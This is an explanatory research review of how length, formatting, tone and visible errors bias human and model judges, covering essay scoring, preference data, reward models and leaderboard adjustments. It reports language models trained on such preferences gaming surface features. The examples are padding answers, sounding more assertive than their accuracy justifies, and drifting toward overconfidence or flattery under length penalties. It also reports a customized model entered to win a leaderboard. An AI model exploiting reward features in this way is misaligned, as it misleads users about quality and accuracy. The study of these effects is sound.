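A program fitted directly to human scores learns to reward whatever the raters consistently rewarded, and it gives extra weight to features that stand in for qualities it can't measure. To fix this, a developer has to change the scores or restrict the features. Rewriting the rubric doesn't help, because the program never uses it. Restricting the features is difficult when several of them carry the same information about length.

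A language model that scores essays from a rubric also has scoring tendencies from its training, and these differ between models. Sunkavalli had 12 models score Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays, although all the models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores. Replacing one model with a newer version shifted the average score by as much as 133 points. A school that changed models between two exams could mistake this shift for a change in its students' writing.

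Developers can correct the model's strictness by comparing its scores with human scores on a small sample. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough for most of the possible improvement. However, adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change the difference between a long essay's score and a short one's. A more flexible correction could change that difference, but if it is fitted to human scores, it will also make the model weight length more like the human raters do.

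Walsh and Ivan's program partly guards against this. Its regression can use only the features that the language model outputs, so human raters who favor long answers can't directly train it to count words. They can still influence it indirectly if, for example, longer answers more often mention several people's points of view and the regression gives that feature too much weight as a result.

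## Length in human preferences between language-model answers

People who compare two answers from a language model tend to choose the longer one. As with essays, the longer answer may be better or may only look more thorough, and records of people's choices can't show which. The clearest recent evidence comes from an experiment with lawyers in which researchers reversed which of two documents was longer.

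### Lawyers and longer documents

For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to judge work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the documents. The researchers created three levels of quality by telling the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and clarity of reasoning.

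In 1,530 comparisons of two documents for the same task, the lawyers chose the one from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. But the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers didn't always pick the longer document, or they would have chosen the higher-level one almost every time. Still, their choices don't show how much they were responding to quality and how much to length.

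The researchers therefore had the model write a new version of the weaker document, with the same quality instructions plus a target length. They set the target to reverse the difference in length, so if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate one would have about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs, each matched to a pair they had judged before. The table shows how often they chose the excellent document.

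| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent document longer | Excellent document shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Overall, the lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell by almost 27 points (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 41), and they now chose the weaker document slightly more than half the time.

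### Separating length from quality

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original preference into two parts. *L* is the part that goes with being longer, and *Q* is the part that comes from everything else that makes the excellent document more attractive. With no preference at all, lawyers would choose it half the time. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of *L* and leaves *Q* alone:

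preference before = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*

preference after = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives *L* = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2, or 13.3 percentage points. Averaging the two preferences and subtracting 0.5 gives *Q* = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The model predicts that lawyers would have chosen the excellent document 57 percent of the time if the two had been equally long.

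These estimates are imprecise because they depend on 12 people. The confidence interval for *L* runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points and the one for *Q* from 0.7 to 13.2, so length could account for anywhere from less than half to nearly all of the advantage. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the intervals don't allow for similarities between judgments of the same task.

The model also assumes that the excellent document gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter. In the example, it is first twice as long as the other document and then two-thirds as long. The difference in words is the same both times, but the proportional difference is smaller after the reversal. If lawyers respond to proportions, length may have helped the excellent document more in the original comparison than it hurt it after the reversal.

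A bigger concern is that the new version may differ in more than length. If the model also reasoned more carefully when it had more room, and this cut the excellent document's remaining advantage by *D* points, the calculation would produce *L* + *D*/2 instead of *L*, and *Q* − *D*/2 instead of *Q*. If *D* were 10 points, the true values would be 8.3 for length and 12.0 for everything else, so length would no longer be the larger part. If the model padded the new version with repetition, the calculation would instead understate the effect of length. The researchers could check whether rewriting alone changes the lawyers' choices by having the model also rewrite the weaker document at its original length.

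Even a perfectly symmetric *L* would not measure only bias. A longer legal document may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is judging it properly. Completeness was one of the six qualities the researchers asked the model to vary. The result shows that lawyers' preferences depended heavily on length or on qualities that came with it, but not how much of that dependence was a mistake.

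### A small gap or a large one

In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap had little effect on how often lawyers chose the better document when it was the longer one. They chose it 64.0 percent of the time when the gap was 337 words or less, 67.1 and 70.7 percent in the next two quarters of the data, and 65.7 percent when the gap was at least 962 words. Yang and colleagues found no reliable trend and suggest that lawyers may respond more to which document is longer than to how much longer it is.

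This doesn't fit the model from the beginning of the report, in which every additional word carries the same weight. One possible reason is that a much longer document looks more thorough but is also more tedious, and the two effects cancel out. The same gap may also mean different things in different tasks, since 300 extra words are a lot in an e-mail and little in a long memo. A modest trend could also easily have been missed, because each quarter contains only about 380 comparisons, and the difference between the quarters with the smallest and largest gaps has a margin of error of about seven points.

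### Preferences in everyday requests

In ordinary conversations with a chatbot, the difference in length can be much smaller. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) analyzed a widely used dataset of about 170,000 human choices released by Anthropic. The preferred answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones, and in most pairs the two answers were nearly equal in length.

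The people who made the choices may have cared about length even though this average difference is small. If the answers in each pair are nearly equal in length, the average difference will be small even when a judge always picks the longer one. The collection also mixes requests for help with requests that a model should refuse, and a short refusal may often be the better answer. People could therefore favor longer answers to one kind of request and shorter answers to the other, leaving an average close to zero.

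In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare language-model answers in seven languages. Five models answered each request, and annotators saw the answers two at a time. For each of 2,205 pairs, they judged separately which answer was more relevant, natural, truthful and safe, and which was better overall, or declared a tie. The table shows how often they favored the longer answer. The percentages are adjusted for ties, so 50 means no preference for longer or shorter answers.

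| Language | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 60.9 |
| French | 78.8 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 78.0 |
| Hindi | 85.6 | 84.2 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 86.7 |
| Norwegian | 55.9 | 48.4 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 58.3 |
| Spanish | 52.9 | 56.7 | 50.6 | 49.3 | 58.4 |
| Urdu | 68.3 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 50.1 | 68.5 |
| Yoruba | 57.6 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 50.9 | 63.9 |

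Even a fair judge would produce some of the differences between criteria. Mikhailov and colleagues defined relevance as how well an answer completes the user's request, and a longer answer can do that more fully. Length has no obvious connection with safety, where annotators declared a tie 95 percent of the time. Ties also explain some of the other figures near 50. French annotators declared a tie on naturalness in 95 percent of pairs, so their 48.6 is almost no evidence of whether they liked longer answers.

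Hindi stands out because annotators favored the longer answer in 85.6 percent of relevance comparisons, compared with 52.9 percent in Spanish. They favored longer Hindi answers almost as often for naturalness, although length alone doesn't make an answer sound more human. This could be a halo effect like the one in essay scoring, since the same person judged all five criteria for a pair. But the longer answers may have been better written. GPT-4o-mini's Hindi answers averaged 298 words, while those from two of the other models averaged about 120 to 125. If GPT-4o-mini also wrote the best Hindi, people who chose its answers for their language would have chosen the longer answer without caring about length.

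Only 15 annotators covered all seven languages, and a single annotator judged each pair, so one person's taste could noticeably change the results for a language. The Hindi result therefore doesn't show that Hindi speakers in general prefer long answers. Annotators also declared ties for overall quality at different rates, in 2 percent of Hindi pairs and 33.5 percent of Urdu pairs. If each tie counts as half a choice, annotators who picked a winner chose the longer answer about 87 percent of the time in Hindi and 78 percent in Urdu, a much smaller gap than in the table.

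### Model judges are a separate matter

Researchers often replace human judges with language models because they are cheaper, and results from model judges can easily be mistaken for evidence about people. Mikhailov and colleagues compared 12 model judges with human annotators on the same pairs of answers. The models favored the longer answer 64.9 percent of the time on average, and the humans 60.2 percent. For overall quality, models and humans favored longer answers about equally often when the lengths were within 25 percent of each other, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the models favored it about nine percentage points more often than the humans did.

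In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human choices between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 test cases. In 248 of them, it chose the longer answer where the human had preferred the shorter one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that models differ. Three of five models favored answers that researchers had lengthened, one preferred the shorter versions, and one had almost no preference.

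### How a small preference produces long answers

A slight human preference for length can have a large effect once engineers use it to train a language model. The usual way to train a reward model assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. If a share *p* of people prefer answer A to answer B, then:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

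Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time when it has 100 extra words. A reward model that learns this exactly will give the longer answer an extra reward of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, which is 0.002 per extra word. A preference this weak would be hard to notice in any single comparison.

Engineers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it originally wrote. Let *s* be the extra reward per word, *σ* the standard deviation of the original answers' lengths, and *β* the strength of the penalty. If the original lengths follow a bell curve and nothing else about the answers affects the reward, full training makes the average answer longer by:

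*sσ*² / *β*

With a standard deviation of 100 words and a *β* of 0.1, the average answer grows by 0.002 × 10,000 / 0.1, or 200 words. A preference that changed only one choice in 20 would double the length of answers that originally averaged 200 words. With a *β* of 0.5, the increase would be only 40 words.

Real training is messier, but it can produce the same pattern. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a language model directly on people's choices in the Anthropic collection. The preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the collection, and they were longer when the penalty was weaker. This method uses no separate reward model, so the problem can arise without one.

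People had compared mostly short answers of similar length, so their choices are also weak evidence of whether they would want an answer twice as long. A reward model trained on those choices may still give longer answers higher scores. The essay-scoring program that rewarded repeated text made a similar mistake.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) drew early attention to this problem in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained a small language model on three collections of preference data. One contained human judgments of answers to general questions, another contained votes from a technical help site, and the third contained better and worse answers that a program had generated. Training lengthened the average answer in all three cases, most for the general questions, where it grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

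To measure how much of the improvement in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. For the general questions, only 2 percent of the gain remained, and the other 98 percent came from the shift to longer answers. This figure is rough, because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15 percent of the gain remained. The share was 27 percent for the program-generated data and 53 percent for the technical questions.

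The reward model for the general questions agreed with the human choice only 61.5 percent of the time, but its rewards had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation with length disappeared and agreement fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. Much of what the reward model had learned from people's choices was evidently to prefer length, a weakness that essay-scoring programs share.

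The researchers also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the original in 56 percent of comparisons, almost as often as the normally trained model did (58 percent). This is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because language models judged the comparisons and may have favored length themselves. The training also changed more than length, since picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text than the formula did but won only 48 percent of the time. Learning to write longer answers may also have taught the model to include more description.

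### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers now know about this problem, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer almost three times as long. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the short and wordy correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

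Length affected all five, but not in the same direction. The oldest usually picked the correct answer when it was the wordy one, but did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, were more likely to pick a short wrong answer than a long correct one. A reader might reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but not a wrong solution because it is short.

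The same reward model can also respond to length differently in different kinds of text. One of the newer models that penalized wordy math solutions still gave somewhat higher rewards to longer answers across a broad set of requests (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model). Those longer answers may have deserved higher rewards. Training depends most on how rewards vary among answers to the same request. Among such answers, the correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 across the five models, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. This suggests that length influences these reward models much less than the one from 2023, although the two studies measured it differently.

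Correcting for length can also cause new problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalizing length during training made one language model's answers shorter but more overconfident.

### Comparing answers and scoring essays

The 13.3-point advantage of longer documents among the lawyers corresponds to an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.5, assuming that the impression a document makes varies from one judgment to the next along a bell curve. This is similar to the average penalties for typed text (0.48) and grammar errors (0.56) in the essay experiments. But raters have no reason to mark down an essay's ideas because someone typed it, whereas some of the lawyers' preference for longer documents may have been justified.

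A person comparing two answers can see at a glance which is longer, whereas an essay rater usually reads one essay at a time and has to judge its length from memory of other essays. Unlike essay raters, people comparing answers often have no rubric, or only the names of a few criteria.

Yang and colleagues had lawyers choose between two documents, and had the same group score some documents one at a time with detailed rubrics, which awarded points for specific content and deducted them for errors and irrelevant material. The higher-level document, which was nearly always the longer one, won 66.9 percent of the direct choices but scored higher only 54.2 percent of the time under the rubrics. Lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a choice and 4.7 minutes to score a document, and the researchers acknowledge that some of this speed in choosing may come from shortcuts such as favoring the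 longer document.

The evidence does not yet show that rubrics protect against length bias. The lawyers' rubrics reduced the advantage of longer documents, but they were also poor at identifying the better document in a pair, because most criteria gave both documents the same points. The researchers did not repeat the length reversal with rubric scores. Essay rubrics also tend to be less specific than the lawyers' rubrics, and essay scores follow length closely even when trained raters use a rubric.

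Training varies widely among people who judge answers. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators completed five practice examples, then spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and wrote a reason for every choice. Public websites, at the other extreme, let anyone vote. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes one such site run by the French government, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length or tone. More training might help these voters read carefully, but it might not remove a preference for length, since experienced essay raters' scores follow length at least as closely as novices' scores do.

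The best argument for rewarding length in timed essays is that it reflects the writer's fluency. That argument doesn't apply to a language model, which can produce 400 words as easily as 100, so the length of its answer is almost no evidence of its ability. Extra words are justified only if they help the reader, and someone who asked a simple question may want one sentence.

The most important difference from essay scoring is that the judgments are used to train the model. Students can learn that long essays score well, as some did before the SAT in 2005, but they still have to write every word before time runs out. A language model in training has no such limit. It produces many thousands of answers, and each round of training makes the features that earned high rewards more common. A bias that would shift an essay's score by a fraction of a point can therefore change how a model answers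 everyone who uses it. Developers may not notice the problem in the original preference data, because it contains few answers as long as those the model now writes. To find out whether people want the longer answers, developers have to ask them to compare the trained model's answers with shorter ones that contain the same information.

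## Polish, visible errors and formatting in human preferences between language-model answers

Language models rarely make spelling or grammar errors, so researchers have to insert such errors into answers to study how people react to them. Other kinds of polish, such as a confident tone, headings and bullet points, vary naturally between answers. Most of the evidence on these comes from large collections of votes, which have the same weakness as correlations between essay scores and length.

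### Planted errors

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) is the closest counterpart to the error experiments in essay scoring. For the study, GPT-4 answered 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in six ways. One answer was correct, three had factual errors of increasing severity, one had an advanced learner's spelling mistakes, and one had an intermediate learner's grammar mistakes. Each had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended errors. Some of the factual errors were glaring, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

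Judges saw two answers to the same question and picked the better one or declared a tie. A group of 377 American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, judged all 5,280 pairings. Twenty people whom the researchers call experts, because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one answer is rated *D* points above another, its expected share of the choices, counting a tie as half, is:

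1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The table gives the ratings and, in brackets, the share that the correct 100-word answer should win against each of the others.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 (52%) | 1,137 (54%) |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 (58%) | 1,024 (69%) |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 (59%) | 892 (83%) |
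| Spelling errors | 1,041 (57%) | 1,138 (53%) |
| Grammar errors | 1,015 (61%) | 1,108 (58%) |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 (67%) | 1,029 (68%) |

Wu and Aji's best-known conclusion, that judges prefer factual errors to brevity or bad grammar, is only partly true of the crowd workers. They favored long answers with major factual errors over short correct ones, but the gap between answers with major factual errors and those with grammar errors was just 10 points, or about 51 choices in 100. The experts ranked answers with major factual errors far below both short correct answers and those with grammar errors. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so their small penalties for spelling and grammar could be due to chance, but their large penalty for major factual errors probably isn't.

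Converted in the same way as the lawyers' results in the previous section, the crowd workers' penalties correspond to a *d* of about 0.25 for spelling and 0.39 for grammar. The pooled penalties in essay scoring were somewhat larger, at 0.38 and 0.56. The crowd workers may have been less attentive, which would shrink every effect. Their agreement with the experts was barely better than chance. GPT-4 also wrote each answer separately, so the answers differed in content as well as errors.

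In a second round, judges compared the answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language. Grammar errors lowered the crowd workers' language ratings by 45 points and their accuracy ratings by 41, although the facts were correct. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its accuracy rating by 93 points. The experts' ratings showed a similar pattern in reverse. Major factual errors lowered their language ratings by 99 points, compared with 117 for grammar errors. These look like the halo effects Jansen and colleagues found when misspellings lowered the scores trainee teachers gave for argument. Separate scales evidently did not prevent such effects in either study.

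### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

A confident tone can make paid checkers miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to be cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers checked the answers for errors, another rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves, about 60 in each style. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

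| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers flagged errors in cautious answers about three times as often as in assertive ones, while the researchers found them there only about half as often as in assertive ones. The crowd workers flagged fewer answers than the researchers did in every style, and less than a quarter as many in every style except cautious, even though they were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

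The researchers' own figures are rough, because the sample was only 60 answers and they knew what they were testing. The difference they found between cautious and assertive answers could be due to chance. But even if both styles contained the same number of errors, the crowd workers' figures would still show that tone affected how many they noticed. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the crowd workers should have flagged fewer errors in them, not more.

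A separate test by Hosking and colleagues suggests that people's overall impression of an answer affects the errors they find in it. The researchers sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that the model had written for a different request. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Lumley observed a similar pattern in raters who formed an impression of an essay first and then looked for scores to match.

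Assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because better answers sound more assertive, or because sounding assertive makes an answer seem better. If the second explanation is even partly right, training on people's choices will make models more assertive than their accuracy justifies. Hosking and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. However, the models differed in much more than how their developers had used human feedback.

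### Tone, emoji and formatting in public votes

Both 2023 experiments used models that are now obsolete. More recent evidence comes from websites where people send their own requests to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by these votes.

In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* reported how votes varied with an answer's tone, which a language model rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. The figures are hard to interpret because the right tone depends on the request.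 The analysis was also observational, and Arena acknowledges that more positive answers may be better in other ways.

Developers have an incentive to exploit such preferences. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered an experimental version on the Arena leaderboard. Arena described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena then changed its policies for developers and added the publicly available version. The experimental version was among the models that dropped in rank when Arena adjusted for formatting, tone and emoji.

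Most chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that websites display as headings, lists and bold type. The data company Scale AI runs a chat service that occasionally asks users to compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that users were more likely to choose answers that were longer and had more formatting. OpenAI's o3 model, which often returned plain text, ranked ninth but rose to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting.

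Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. But models that reason before answering take longer, and they often gave better answers to difficult requests, so some of this preference may be justified.

### Adjusting votes for style

Arena's method of separating style from quality starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the leaderboard, added terms for the style of the two answers. The probability that model A's answer beats model B's is:

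1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* = *A* − *B* + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄

*A* and *B* are the strengths of the two models. The four *z* terms measure how much the answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold type, and each *g* is the weight voters give that difference. A regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and weights together. A model's place on the adjusted leaderboard then depends only on its strength.

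For each feature, *z* is a normalized version of this ratio:

(amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in both answers)

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. A 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS estimated the weights with different combinations of terms in the regression.

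| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If *z* is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56 percent of the time. An answer equal to its rival in length and quality, but one standard deviation higher on each of the three kinds of formatting, would win only about 52 percent of the time. The formatting weights are much larger when the regression leaves out length, because longer answers usually have more lists and headings. Much of the apparent preference for formatting in these votes is therefore hard to distinguish from a preference for length.

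The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Suppose B wins 55 percent of its votes against A, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer but have the same formatting. Without style terms, B's lead in strength is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Subtracting the length weight of 0.25 leaves B 0.05 behind. The adjusted leaderboard would put A first, and B would be expected to win only 49 percent of votes if the answers were equally long.

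In August 2024 the adjustment dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. These changes in rank look larger than they are because many models had similar scores, so a small change in score could move one past several others.

Arena still adjusts for unwanted influences on votes, but its adjustments vary. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default again on its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added two terms for votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

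### Does the adjustment remove real quality?

An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is usually both longer and better than one that gives only a conclusion, so treating all of the length effect as style would give the longer answer too little credit. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't rule out this objection.

The regression gives each model its own strength, so it estimates the length weight from how a model's results change when its answers are longer than usual compared with its opponent's. The weight therefore can't arise just because stronger models generally write longer answers. But a model may write more on subjects where its answers are also better, and then the weight will partly reflect real quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues had the same difficulty when they adjusted essay scores for students' proficiency in English.

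The votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of the length effect is unrelated to quality. In the example, B keeps its lead unless that share is at least 80 percent. If the share is 50 percent, the right correction is about 0.12, and B still wins 52 percent of votes between answers of equal length.

LMSYS responds that readers can see both rankings. The original leaderboard shows which models people prefer as they are, and the adjusted one shows which they would probably prefer if the answers were similar in length and formatting. This is a fair defense as long as nobody reads the adjusted ranking as a measure of pure quality. The original ranking isn't a neutral measure of quality either, because using it that way assumes that voters are right whenever they reward length or formatting.

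Randomized experiments would provide better evidence, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run them. Formatting should be easier to test than length because a program can remove headings and bold type without changing the words. A website could then randomly show some voters the formatted version of an answer and others the plain one.

### When suppressing one feature strengthens another

Unlike adjusting a leaderboard, which changes only the ranking, adjusting a reward model changes what a language model learns. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one surface feature during training can push a model toward another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

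Researchers trained a small version of Llama 3.2 with a reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in an answer. They did four training runs each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

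The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly and expressed more confidence. Its confidence also predicted less well whether an answer was correct. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so checking only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed these problems.

The likely mechanism is simple. Expressing doubt takes words, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident. If length and confidence follow a joint bell curve in the model's original answers, with a correlation of *r*, a penalty on length alone changes average confidence by:

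*r* × change in average length

If answer length and confidence have a correlation of −0.3, a penalty that shortens answers by half a standard deviation raises confidence by 0.15 standard deviations, even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. Lamparth and colleagues report that reward models tend to reward confidence, which would strengthen the incentive to drop expressions of doubt.

Brevity may also have directly caused part of the fall in trivia accuracy, since a model pushed to give shorter answers may do less reasoning before answering. The experiment shows that substitution can happen, but it used only one small language model and one reward model, and no people judged the answers, so it can't establish how common substitution is.

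Penalizing length might also increase agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favor flattery. In their own training runs, however, the model did not become significantly more likely to give in to users.

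A correction for length can also overshoot. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing the link between reward and length. Across a broad set of requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. But among answers to the same request, four of the five models now favored shorter ones, and in three of those four this bias was stronger than the original bias for or against length. The method also lowered one reward model's accuracy at picking correct solutions to math problems by 3.6 percentage points.

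These failures are easy to miss because developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and change only the language model that the developer then trains. The test result is therefore the same each time, but training can end in any of the three outcomes.

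They recommend training at least two different language models with the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as accuracy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve found that answers improved after training but did not report what happened to the other features.

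### Comparison with the essay experiments

Bad spelling and grammar reduce the votes a language-model answer gets, much as they lower essay scores, and they seem to lower ratings of the answer's accuracy too. The lost votes are easier to justify than the lower scores in Marshall's experiments, because Wu and Aji asked which answer was better, whereas Marshall told teachers to ignore errors.

Appearance also affects how people judge both essays and language-model answers. Formatting mostly helps an answer, but essays often scored lower when they were typed rather than handwritten. This difference may be partly because typing made students' errors easier to see, and language models make few errors of that kind. The preference for headings and lists seems more like the advantage of SAT essays that reached a second page, since formatting and a second page both make a text look more substantial.

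There is much less evidence on vocabulary here than in essay scoring. Hosking and colleagues found that answers in complex language got slightly higher quality ratings, but the models had written them from scratch, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in the simple ones. A more direct test would replace words in a finished answer with rarer synonyms, as Ul-Huda did with a TOEFL essay. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presents the same scientific ideas in different writing styles, but tests language models as judges, not people.

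Research on language-model answers offers only indirect evidence on whether warning raters about bias helps. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers' quality ratings followed an answer's errors more closely when the workers had first checked it against a list of error types, so a checklist can change what people pay attention to. But the comparison did not test whether the checklist reduced the influence of tone, and in the separate experiment on tone, crowd workers with a similar checklist still missed most factual errors in assertive answers. An experiment like the one by Jansen and colleagues could test a warning directly by telling half of the annotators that a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice, then comparing how many errors each half finds in assertive and cautious versions of the same answers.
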